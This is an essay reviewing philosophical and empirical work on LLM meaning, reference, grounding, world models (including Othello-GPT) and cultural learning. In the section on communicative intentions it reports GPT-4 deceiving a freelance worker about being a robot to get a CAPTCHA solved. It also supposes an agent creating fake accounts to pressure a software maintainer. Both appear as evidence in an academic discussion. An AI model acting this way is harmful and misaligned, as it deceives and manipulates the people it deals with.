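Two people can draw all the same inferences with a word and still refer to different things. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves exactly like water but isn't H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet each group would have been referring to the liquid on its own planet. Putnam and Saul Kripke concluded that reference depends heavily on facts outside a speaker's head, especially on a word's history. This view is called externalism.

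Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to LLMs. Their main example is Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. What he writes is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is a falsehood about Peano. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so that belief can't be what makes his word refer to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing about anyone. The argument then goes as follows:

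1. A speaker can refer to something without having encountered it or knowing anything substantive about it, as Luke does.
2. What settles the reference is the word's history in the speaker's community, or the speaker's deference to experts. People who can't tell elms from beeches still mean beeches by "beech".
3. LLMs learn from text in which people used words that have such histories.
4. So if an LLM belongs to the community in the relevant sense, its words refer too.

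Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether LLMs' words refer depends on whether LLMs belong to our speech community, and that a lack of experience with apples or mathematicians is less of an obstacle than it seems. They don't claim to have shown that LLMs do belong. To make membership more plausible, they imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has learned to converse through a text screen. Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer. But Izzy has a human brain and presumably human intentions, so his case doesn't help with the main objection to the argument, which is about intentions.

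Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If you hear of Napoleon and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, you aren't referring to the emperor. Gary Ostertag objects to externalists about LLMs that it is unclear whether LLMs can form this intention. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention must be very lightweight, because young children refer to things without an explicit idea of a speech community. They leave open whether LLMs have even a lightweight one.

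Millière and Buckner describe two bolder answers. Steffen Koch argues that an LLM's design can replace the intention, which was supposed to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, because a system built to reproduce patterns in its training data already does that. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement of an intention. Citing involuntary reference and children's competence with words, she argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass reference on. She still needs to explain why the aardvark's owner doesn't refer to the emperor, perhaps by saying that the owner has introduced a new name instead of repeating an old one. The example also raises a difficulty for Koch, because an LLM will use "Napoleon" for an aardvark if a user tells it that Napoleon is one, so its design doesn't keep every use in line with the training data.

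### The novel reference problem

The aardvark's owner supplies the new name, but Lederman and Mahowald describe cases in which the LLM supplies it. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and write about that person under an invented name. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. In a stronger case, an LLM makes a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until then.

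These cases are a problem for bibliotechnism, a view that Lederman and Mahowald otherwise defend. According to bibliotechnism, an LLM's text has meaning in the way a photocopy does, by inheriting it from something a person wrote. This can explain how new sentences made of old words have meaning. A program that picked words at random would produce a sensible sentence only by luck, and that sentence would be as meaningless as one blown into the sand by the wind. An LLM, by contrast, produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. But an invented name has no earlier use from which to inherit a reference.

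Lederman and Mahowald look for a human intention that could supply the reference but find none satisfactory. The user's intention fails, for instance, because the story would still seem to be about Robespierre if a random process had generated the prompt. The reader's intention is more promising, but it would make too many things meaningful. If frogs had evolved to croak something like "rain" before wet weather, listeners could learn from the croak, but it still wouldn't be an English word.

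Perhaps the LLM itself has the intention. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this would follow naturally from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. A good explanation has to be accurate, apply in many situations and make predictions easy to derive. Interpretationism would also answer Ostertag, because its requirements for having intentions are weak enough for LLMs to meet. Many philosophers reject it because they think such requirements are too weak. Pepp suggests that novel reference needs only a more primitive ability to have a particular object in mind.

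### Can RLHF ground a text-only model?

Coelho Mollo and Millière want to show that some of an LLM's internal states are about the world, which requires more than inheriting words. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, such as linking words to sensory representations or to a database. Most of these only link one representation to another, as Harnad's dictionary does. Only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents, solves the problem. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that this is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

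Coelho Mollo and Millière now state two conditions for referential grounding. The internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. The link to the world can be indirect. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about uranium. The selection condition is meant to explain error, since a state misrepresents when it fails to do what it was selected for.

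Next-token prediction doesn't obviously meet the second condition, because the right answer is whatever token came next in the text, even if the text was false. RLHF changes the standard by rewarding truthful answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Training therefore preserves internal states that help the model get facts right because of the information they carry. If this is correct, a text-only model can be grounded, and a model that also processes images might still represent only patterns of pixels.

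The obvious objection to relying on human raters is that they reward what they believe, which isn't always true. If the raters all accept some popular myth, training will push the model towards repeating it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accordingly concludes that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs. The objection is strong because, even where the raters' beliefs are correct, we can't tell from the training history whether the model's states were selected to track those beliefs or the facts. Automatic checks would suit Coelho Mollo and Millière better, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but such checks cover only a small part of what LLMs write about.

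Lederman and Mahowald object that models without RLHF also produce text that seems meaningful. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a partial answer, suggesting more tentatively that prediction alone may ground a model in a narrow domain such as a board game, where tracking the board helps the model predict the next move.

### The argument that LLM outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words alone never determine what someone has said. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that what Sita said is false. Her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though her listeners would all interpret it differently. Intentions also determine whom "she" refers to, and whether "tall" means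 tall for a five-year-old or for an adult.

The same point applies to words that aren't ambiguous, because any string of marks could mean endlessly many things in different possible languages. Conventions narrow down the meaning, but something has to make it true that a speaker is following one set of conventions and not another. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the speaker's beliefs and intentions connect an utterance to a particular convention. The speaker needn't consciously reflect on these, so the requirement doesn't exclude children. Sita meets it because she has separate concepts of the animal and the sports equipment, and one of them leads her to speak.

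Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that LLMs have nothing comparable. The tokens LLMs process often aren't units of meaning. A Transformer could just as well be processing amino acids, and nothing in the numbers it processes marks them as language. They imagine English*, which has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English and would write the same things. They conclude that readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. This "ersatz meaning" is useful, and people can gain knowledge through it.

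One of Millière and Buckner's supporting claims is wrong. They say that a Transformer gives "bat" the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, but that is true only of the vector that enters the first block. Attention then adds information from the surrounding words, so "bat" gets one vector after "the cricketer swung his" and another after "the cave was home to a". An LLM may therefore have something like Sita's two concepts.

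The English* case is harder to answer, but an externalist can compare it with Twin Earth. People there say the same things about "water" as we do, and their word still refers to something, a different liquid. Likewise, a model trained on English* could mean what speakers of English* mean. This reply works only if a model can inherit meaning from the people who wrote its training text, so the dispute again depends on whether inheriting a meaning requires an intention.

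### Communicative intentions

Even if an LLM's words refer, it may not intend to communicate anything. Millière and Buckner describe communicative intentions as relatively stable and consistent with a speaker's other beliefs and aims. These intentions are also often nested. For example, a professor may intend to explain an objection to utilitarianism as part of a broader intention to teach a class. Millière and Buckner thought in 2024 that LLMs lacked such intentions because they were inconsistent and couldn't plan or pursue goals over the long term. A model that gave accurate facts about birds when prompted to answer as a bird scientist might write that birds don't exist when prompted to answer as a conspiracy theorist.

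Without communicative intentions, an LLM's sentences might have no definite meaning. Suppose an LLM ends a paragraph about a retiring chief executive with "She left the company in a strong position." This could mean that the company was in a strong position or that she was, and a human author would normally have meant one of these. Millière and Buckner ask whether there is any fact about which one the LLM meant. Researchers could check whether the model's internal states connect "in a strong position" to the company or to her. Finding such a connection would show which reading was correct, but not that the model intended to inform anyone.

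Millière and Buckner also discuss a case from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that they think may count against the claim that LLMs are incapable of communicative intentions. During a safety test, the model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The model had thus planned to deceive someone and used language to do it. But a human had set the overall goal, and the case was a single anecdote about a system that outsiders couldn't examine. Millière and Buckner call for controlled studies.

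### Planning by agents in 2026

The claim about planning no longer holds for systems built on LLMs. By late 2026, agents, which run a model repeatedly with tools and a record of earlier steps, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent can't do that without keeping to a goal, breaking it into parts and changing its approach when something fails. Millière and Buckner had come closer to accepting this in their 2026 survey, where they granted that many agents arguably adjust their behaviour to achieve goals, but still called LLMs "more like passive tools than self-initiating actors".

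That description would be hard to apply to an agent that deceived people in pursuit of its goal. For example, an agent trying to get a change accepted into a software project might make fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The accounts would work only if the maintainer believed real people were behind them, so it would be difficult to explain the behaviour without supposing that the agent aimed to create a false belief. The behaviour would also fit Grice's definition fairly well, because this kind of pressure works by getting the maintainer to recognise what the supposed people want.

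To improve on the CAPTCHA anecdote, researchers would have to replay such a case many times and vary the details. If the agent, when asked separately, called this kind of pressure wrong, that would support Millière and Buckner's point about inconsistency, since its behaviour wouldn't match its stated judgement. This wouldn't be decisive, because people also do things they say are wrong, and we don't conclude that they have no intentions.

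The rest of the 2024 case is weaker than it was. Agents usually get their goals from users or developers, but employees get many of their goals from other people too. The inconsistency between sessions matters much less if the intentions belong to a single run of an agent rather than to the model as a whole, since one run can pursue the same goal from beginning to end. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly ask whether the representational content in such a system belongs to the underlying model, to a planning module or to the whole system over time.

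## World models and cultural learning

An LLM could use "campfire" and "log" to refer to campfires and logs without representing the fact that wet logs burn badly. For that it would need some representation of how things behave and affect each other, which is roughly what researchers call a world model. In machine learning, the term often means an internal simulation that an artificial agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. LLMs don't learn by acting and observing the results, so Millière and Buckner (2024) adapt the idea and ask whether LLMs have internal representations that let them interpret and produce language consistent with how the world works.

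Blockhead stores a reply to every remark about campfires, but no part of it represents a campfire. So a world model that guides an LLM's replies would distinguish the LLM from Blockhead, even though good replies alone can't.

### Writing text games

The behavioural evidence in Part I comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-4 the Python code of a simple text game about an everyday task, such as building a campfire, and asked it to write a game about a different task. In 28% of cases, GPT-4 produced a game that ran. The figure rose to 57% when it could see Python's error messages and correct its code. The reasoning is that a model that can program a small environment can probably also represent how its objects interact.

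Millière and Buckner call this "very tentative evidence". Behaviour alone can't show whether GPT-4 represented those interactions or relied on shallow shortcuts, and outsiders couldn't examine its internal states because OpenAI hadn't released its parameters. The measure is also weak because a game can run without errors and still let the player light a fire under water. Python's error messages identify problems in the code but not in the game's physics, so the rise from 28% to 57% is mainly evidence that GPT-4 could debug programs.

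### Is an efficient representation learned?

There is also a theoretical reason to expect world models. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) points out that people write documents to achieve particular goals. A training corpus is full of contradictions, but a single document usually reflects one author's fairly consistent outlook. A model can therefore predict the rest of a document better if it infers from the opening lines what the author believes and wants. Andreas argues that even the error-prone models of 2022 did this to some extent.

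Millière and Buckner illustrate the point with the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17. Storing this as the prime numbers in order is more efficient than memorising each number, and the rule also predicts the next number, 19. They suggest that a model might likewise predict descriptions of physical events better if it represented some of the physics.

However, training won't necessarily find a representation just because it would be efficient. Training favours whatever reduces prediction error, and a large network may have room to memorise the list. In Part II, Millière and Buckner say that for a model to learn such a representation, the text must contain enough information about the relevant part of the world, and the pressure to predict tokens must be strong enough to make the model represent it. They say that neither condition is guaranteed, because networks tend to use shortcuts until these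 stop improving their predictions.

An experiment described in Part II shows how a network can get past that stage. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small Transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks first memorised the training sums and failed on new ones. Much later they suddenly began to get new sums right. Nanda and colleagues found that the networks had learned to turn numbers into rotations. In the simplest version, a number $a$ on a clock with $P$ hours becomes the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi a/P$, and the network adds two angles using identities such as

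$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b.$$

The network then rotates the result back by each possible answer and picks the one that undoes the rotation exactly. This method was already forming while scores on new sums were still low. The memorised answers disappeared only because the training procedure kept shrinking the network's weights, which penalised storing them. Efficiency mattered here because of that penalty, and the "world" the network modelled was clock arithmetic.

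### Othello-GPT

The clearest evidence of a world model comes from another small network. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a Transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the names of the squares played, each represented by one of 60 tokens. The researchers gave it no explicit information about the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to C5.

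On games it hadn't seen, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a second copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

They then used probes, small classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's internal activations. The best probes were wrong about whether a square was empty, black or white 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. But a network can contain information without using it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

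Li and colleagues therefore intervened. They altered the activations $x$ until the probe reported a board $B'$ on which one square had changed, by repeatedly applying

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading of the board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far it is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. They did this in several successive layers because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. Changing a square also changes which moves are legal, so if the network was using its representation of the board, its predicted moves should have changed accordingly.

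After the intervention, the network's predictions closely matched the altered boards, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal ones it included. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards. The intervention worked just as well on boards that could never occur in legal play, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. That result is hard to explain as interpolation between remembered positions, because no training game could have contained such a board.

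Li and colleagues thought that Othello-GPT encoded the board in a complicated way, because linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white misread at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Nanda and colleagues, showed that the network instead records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that linear probes can read this accurately. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a representation is missing, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong categories.

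The finding also isn't limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned similar representations of the board. But Othello has fixed rules and 64 squares. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* counts Othello-GPT as a clear case of tracking the state of a world, but adds that this doesn't guarantee that an LLM could track the real world, which is noisy and open-ended.

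### A bag of heuristics

In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner define a world model minimally, as a representation that preserves the structure of a system's environment and affects the system's behaviour. The system's success must also depend on the correspondence between the representation and the environment, as Othello-GPT's does, because one can find some correspondence between almost any two things. They then ask whether a world model should meet stricter standards.

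One such standard is global coherence, which requires the representation to be consistent with the rules of the whole domain. Millière and Buckner doubt that Othello-GPT meets it, because researchers who examined the network's neurons in 2024 found what looked like a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron becomes active if a player has just taken A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board, and later layers have to correct it when it is wrong.

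The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact method, but a network of this size may not be able to use one. A person can remember the board and update it after each move. A Transformer finishes working out the board for one move only in a late layer, so the early layers that start on the next board can't use it.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested coherence through behaviour instead. They first warn that a program can make mostly legal moves without tracking the state of the game. In a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes legal moves more than 99% of the time, because columns fill up only near the end.

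Their own standard looks at whole sequences. Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of continuations that the true rules allow from a state $q$, and let $L^m(s)$ be the set that the model accepts after a sequence of moves $s$. The model has recovered the rules if

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

for every state $q$ and every sequence $s$ that leads to it. A model can fail by treating two routes to the same state differently, which the compression score measures, or by failing to tell different states apart, which the distinction scores measure. A perfect model would score 1 on each.

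| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan taxi routes, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan routes, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest paths navigated very well by ordinary measures. Nearly all its turns were legal, and it found the shortest path between new pairs of places 97% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. A map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets would have been far more compact than the model's 89 million parameters, but training didn't produce one. This is a direct counterexample to the inference that a model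 will learn something because it would be efficient to do so.

Millière and Buckner cite this work as evidence that Othello-GPT lacks global coherence, but the results are mixed. The model trained on championship games failed badly, while the one trained on random games passed and still completed 97% of games legally when 10% of its moves were replaced. Researchers found the heuristics in this second model. So if coherence depends on what a system can do, a bag of heuristics can achieve it. Othello-GPT lacks coherence only if coherence requires a single compact algorithm, and human knowledge of a city might not meet that requirement either.

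Vafa and colleagues note that random data led to better world models than real data did. But the random datasets were also much larger, with 20 million Othello games against about 140,000 from championships. People write text for a purpose, as in championship play, but LLMs train on enormous amounts of it, so the comparison doesn't show which result to expect for LLMs. The exact scores depend on how improbable a continuation must be to count as rejected. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that avoids choosing such a threshold.

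The other strict standard is offline planning, in which a system uses its model to simulate possible futures before acting. Millière and Buckner find no evidence that Othello-GPT does this, which is unsurprising because planning would not have helped it predict random moves. A fair test needs a model whose training rewards planning.

### World models in actual LLMs

Vafa and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on puzzles about who sits where. It solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the seating of three people. But when different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, resulting in a compression score of 0.21.

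A newer experiment helps explain how a model could represent the layout of a world and still get questions about it wrong. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) assigned fruit names to points on a hidden grid and showed LLMs a random walk through it as a list of fruits. They then gave the models a few pairs of fruits that lay two steps apart in one direction, and asked which fruit lay two steps in the same direction from a new starting point.

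Without examples, models did poorly on this task, although probes could recover the grid from their activations. They did much better after seeing worked examples from other grids, where the fruits were in different places. The examples moved the internal map to a different part of the model's vector space without making it more accurate, and removing the map then damaged the answers more than removing random information of the same size. Matsutani and colleagues found the improvement in nine models from seven families, and analyzed the internals of three small Qwen models most closely.

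This is good evidence that LLMs can build a map from text and use it. It also shows why Millière and Buckner require both information and use, since a model may have the information without using it much. But the map was of a tiny artificial world, and the models had to work it out from the prompt. Evidence from ordinary language is so far more behavioural. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even small models can track things in realistic stories better than people do, but describes the wider evidence for world models as inconsistent across domains.

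Millière and Buckner left many of their questions to research on model internals, and acknowledged in Part II that much of this research used toy models, which are easier to interpret than LLMs. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) calls superposition a central challenge in identifying world models. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron often helps to represent several unrelated features.

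The difficulty affects some questions about world models more than others. Researchers can show that a model uses a map by finding the map and checking that altering it changes the model's answers. They would need something much closer to a complete account of the network to show that it has no map, or that a single coherent map underlies all its answers.

### The ratchet effect

Part I's last topic is whether LLMs could add to human knowledge as well as draw on it. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, which holds its position after each turn, because each generation takes up problems where the previous one left them and makes further progress. On his account, only humans do this, though chimpanzees also learn from each other and different groups have different techniques for fishing for termites.

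Machines had already contributed to this process by 2024. Players of Go and chess were learning from the strategies of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and researchers had extracted knowledge about materials from a simple model of word meanings. Millière and Buckner point out that in these cases people interpreted the discoveries and passed them on. They ask whether an LLM could do this itself, which would mean recognising what was new about a solution and explaining why it was an advance.

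Millière and Buckner also ask whether LLMs can solve new kinds of problem, and borrow three levels of generalisation from the AI researcher François Chollet. Local generalisation means handling new data of a familiar kind within a known range of tasks. Broad generalisation covers a wide range of tasks and environments, with data that differ modestly from what the system has seen. Extreme generalisation means handling tasks unlike anything in earlier data. They thought that the LLMs of 2024 had reached the local level and perhaps the broad one, but often struggled with tasks that were uncommon in their training data. To participate fully in the ratchet, LLMs would probably need better world models and more advanced communicative intentions, which "might lie beyond the reach of current architectures".

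### Finding results and explaining them

To take full part in the cultural ratchet, a system must both find a solution and explain why it is an advance. AlphaZero found strategies that taught expert players something new, but it couldn't explain why they worked. A machine can therefore add to human knowledge without explaining its solutions, as long as people can work out the explanation.

In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner report that LLMs are increasingly proficient at advanced mathematics competition problems, which require valid step-by-step proofs. It is less clear what level of generalisation this shows, because Chollet's levels measure how novel a task is, not how difficult, and proving theorems is a familiar kind of task even when the theorem is new. The people who set a competition problem also already know its answer, so solving one isn't in itself a contribution to knowledge.

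In the grid experiment, Matsutani and colleagues found that worked examples from other worlds also improved performance on ARC-AGI, Chollet's benchmark, in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. This suggests that an LLM's performance on new tasks depends partly on what is in its prompt, and not only on its architecture, though it doesn't show that LLMs have mastered such tasks.

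In computer science, researchers have built on a model's discovery, as Tomasello's ratchet requires. One of the standard problems involved, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that the time this takes must grow roughly as $n^2$ for a list of $n$ numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, reduced the exponent to 1.9992. In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams says that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. The model contributed to cumulative knowledge even though people did at least part of the work of making its discovery easier to use.

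Millière and Buckner's 2024 judgement therefore needs two separate tests. Giving models unsolved problems would show whether they can find something new, but not whether they can identify what matters in their own discoveries and teach it to others. One way to test this would be to give mathematicians a model's explanation of a new proof, without help from anyone who had worked on it, and see whether they could use the main idea to solve a different problem.
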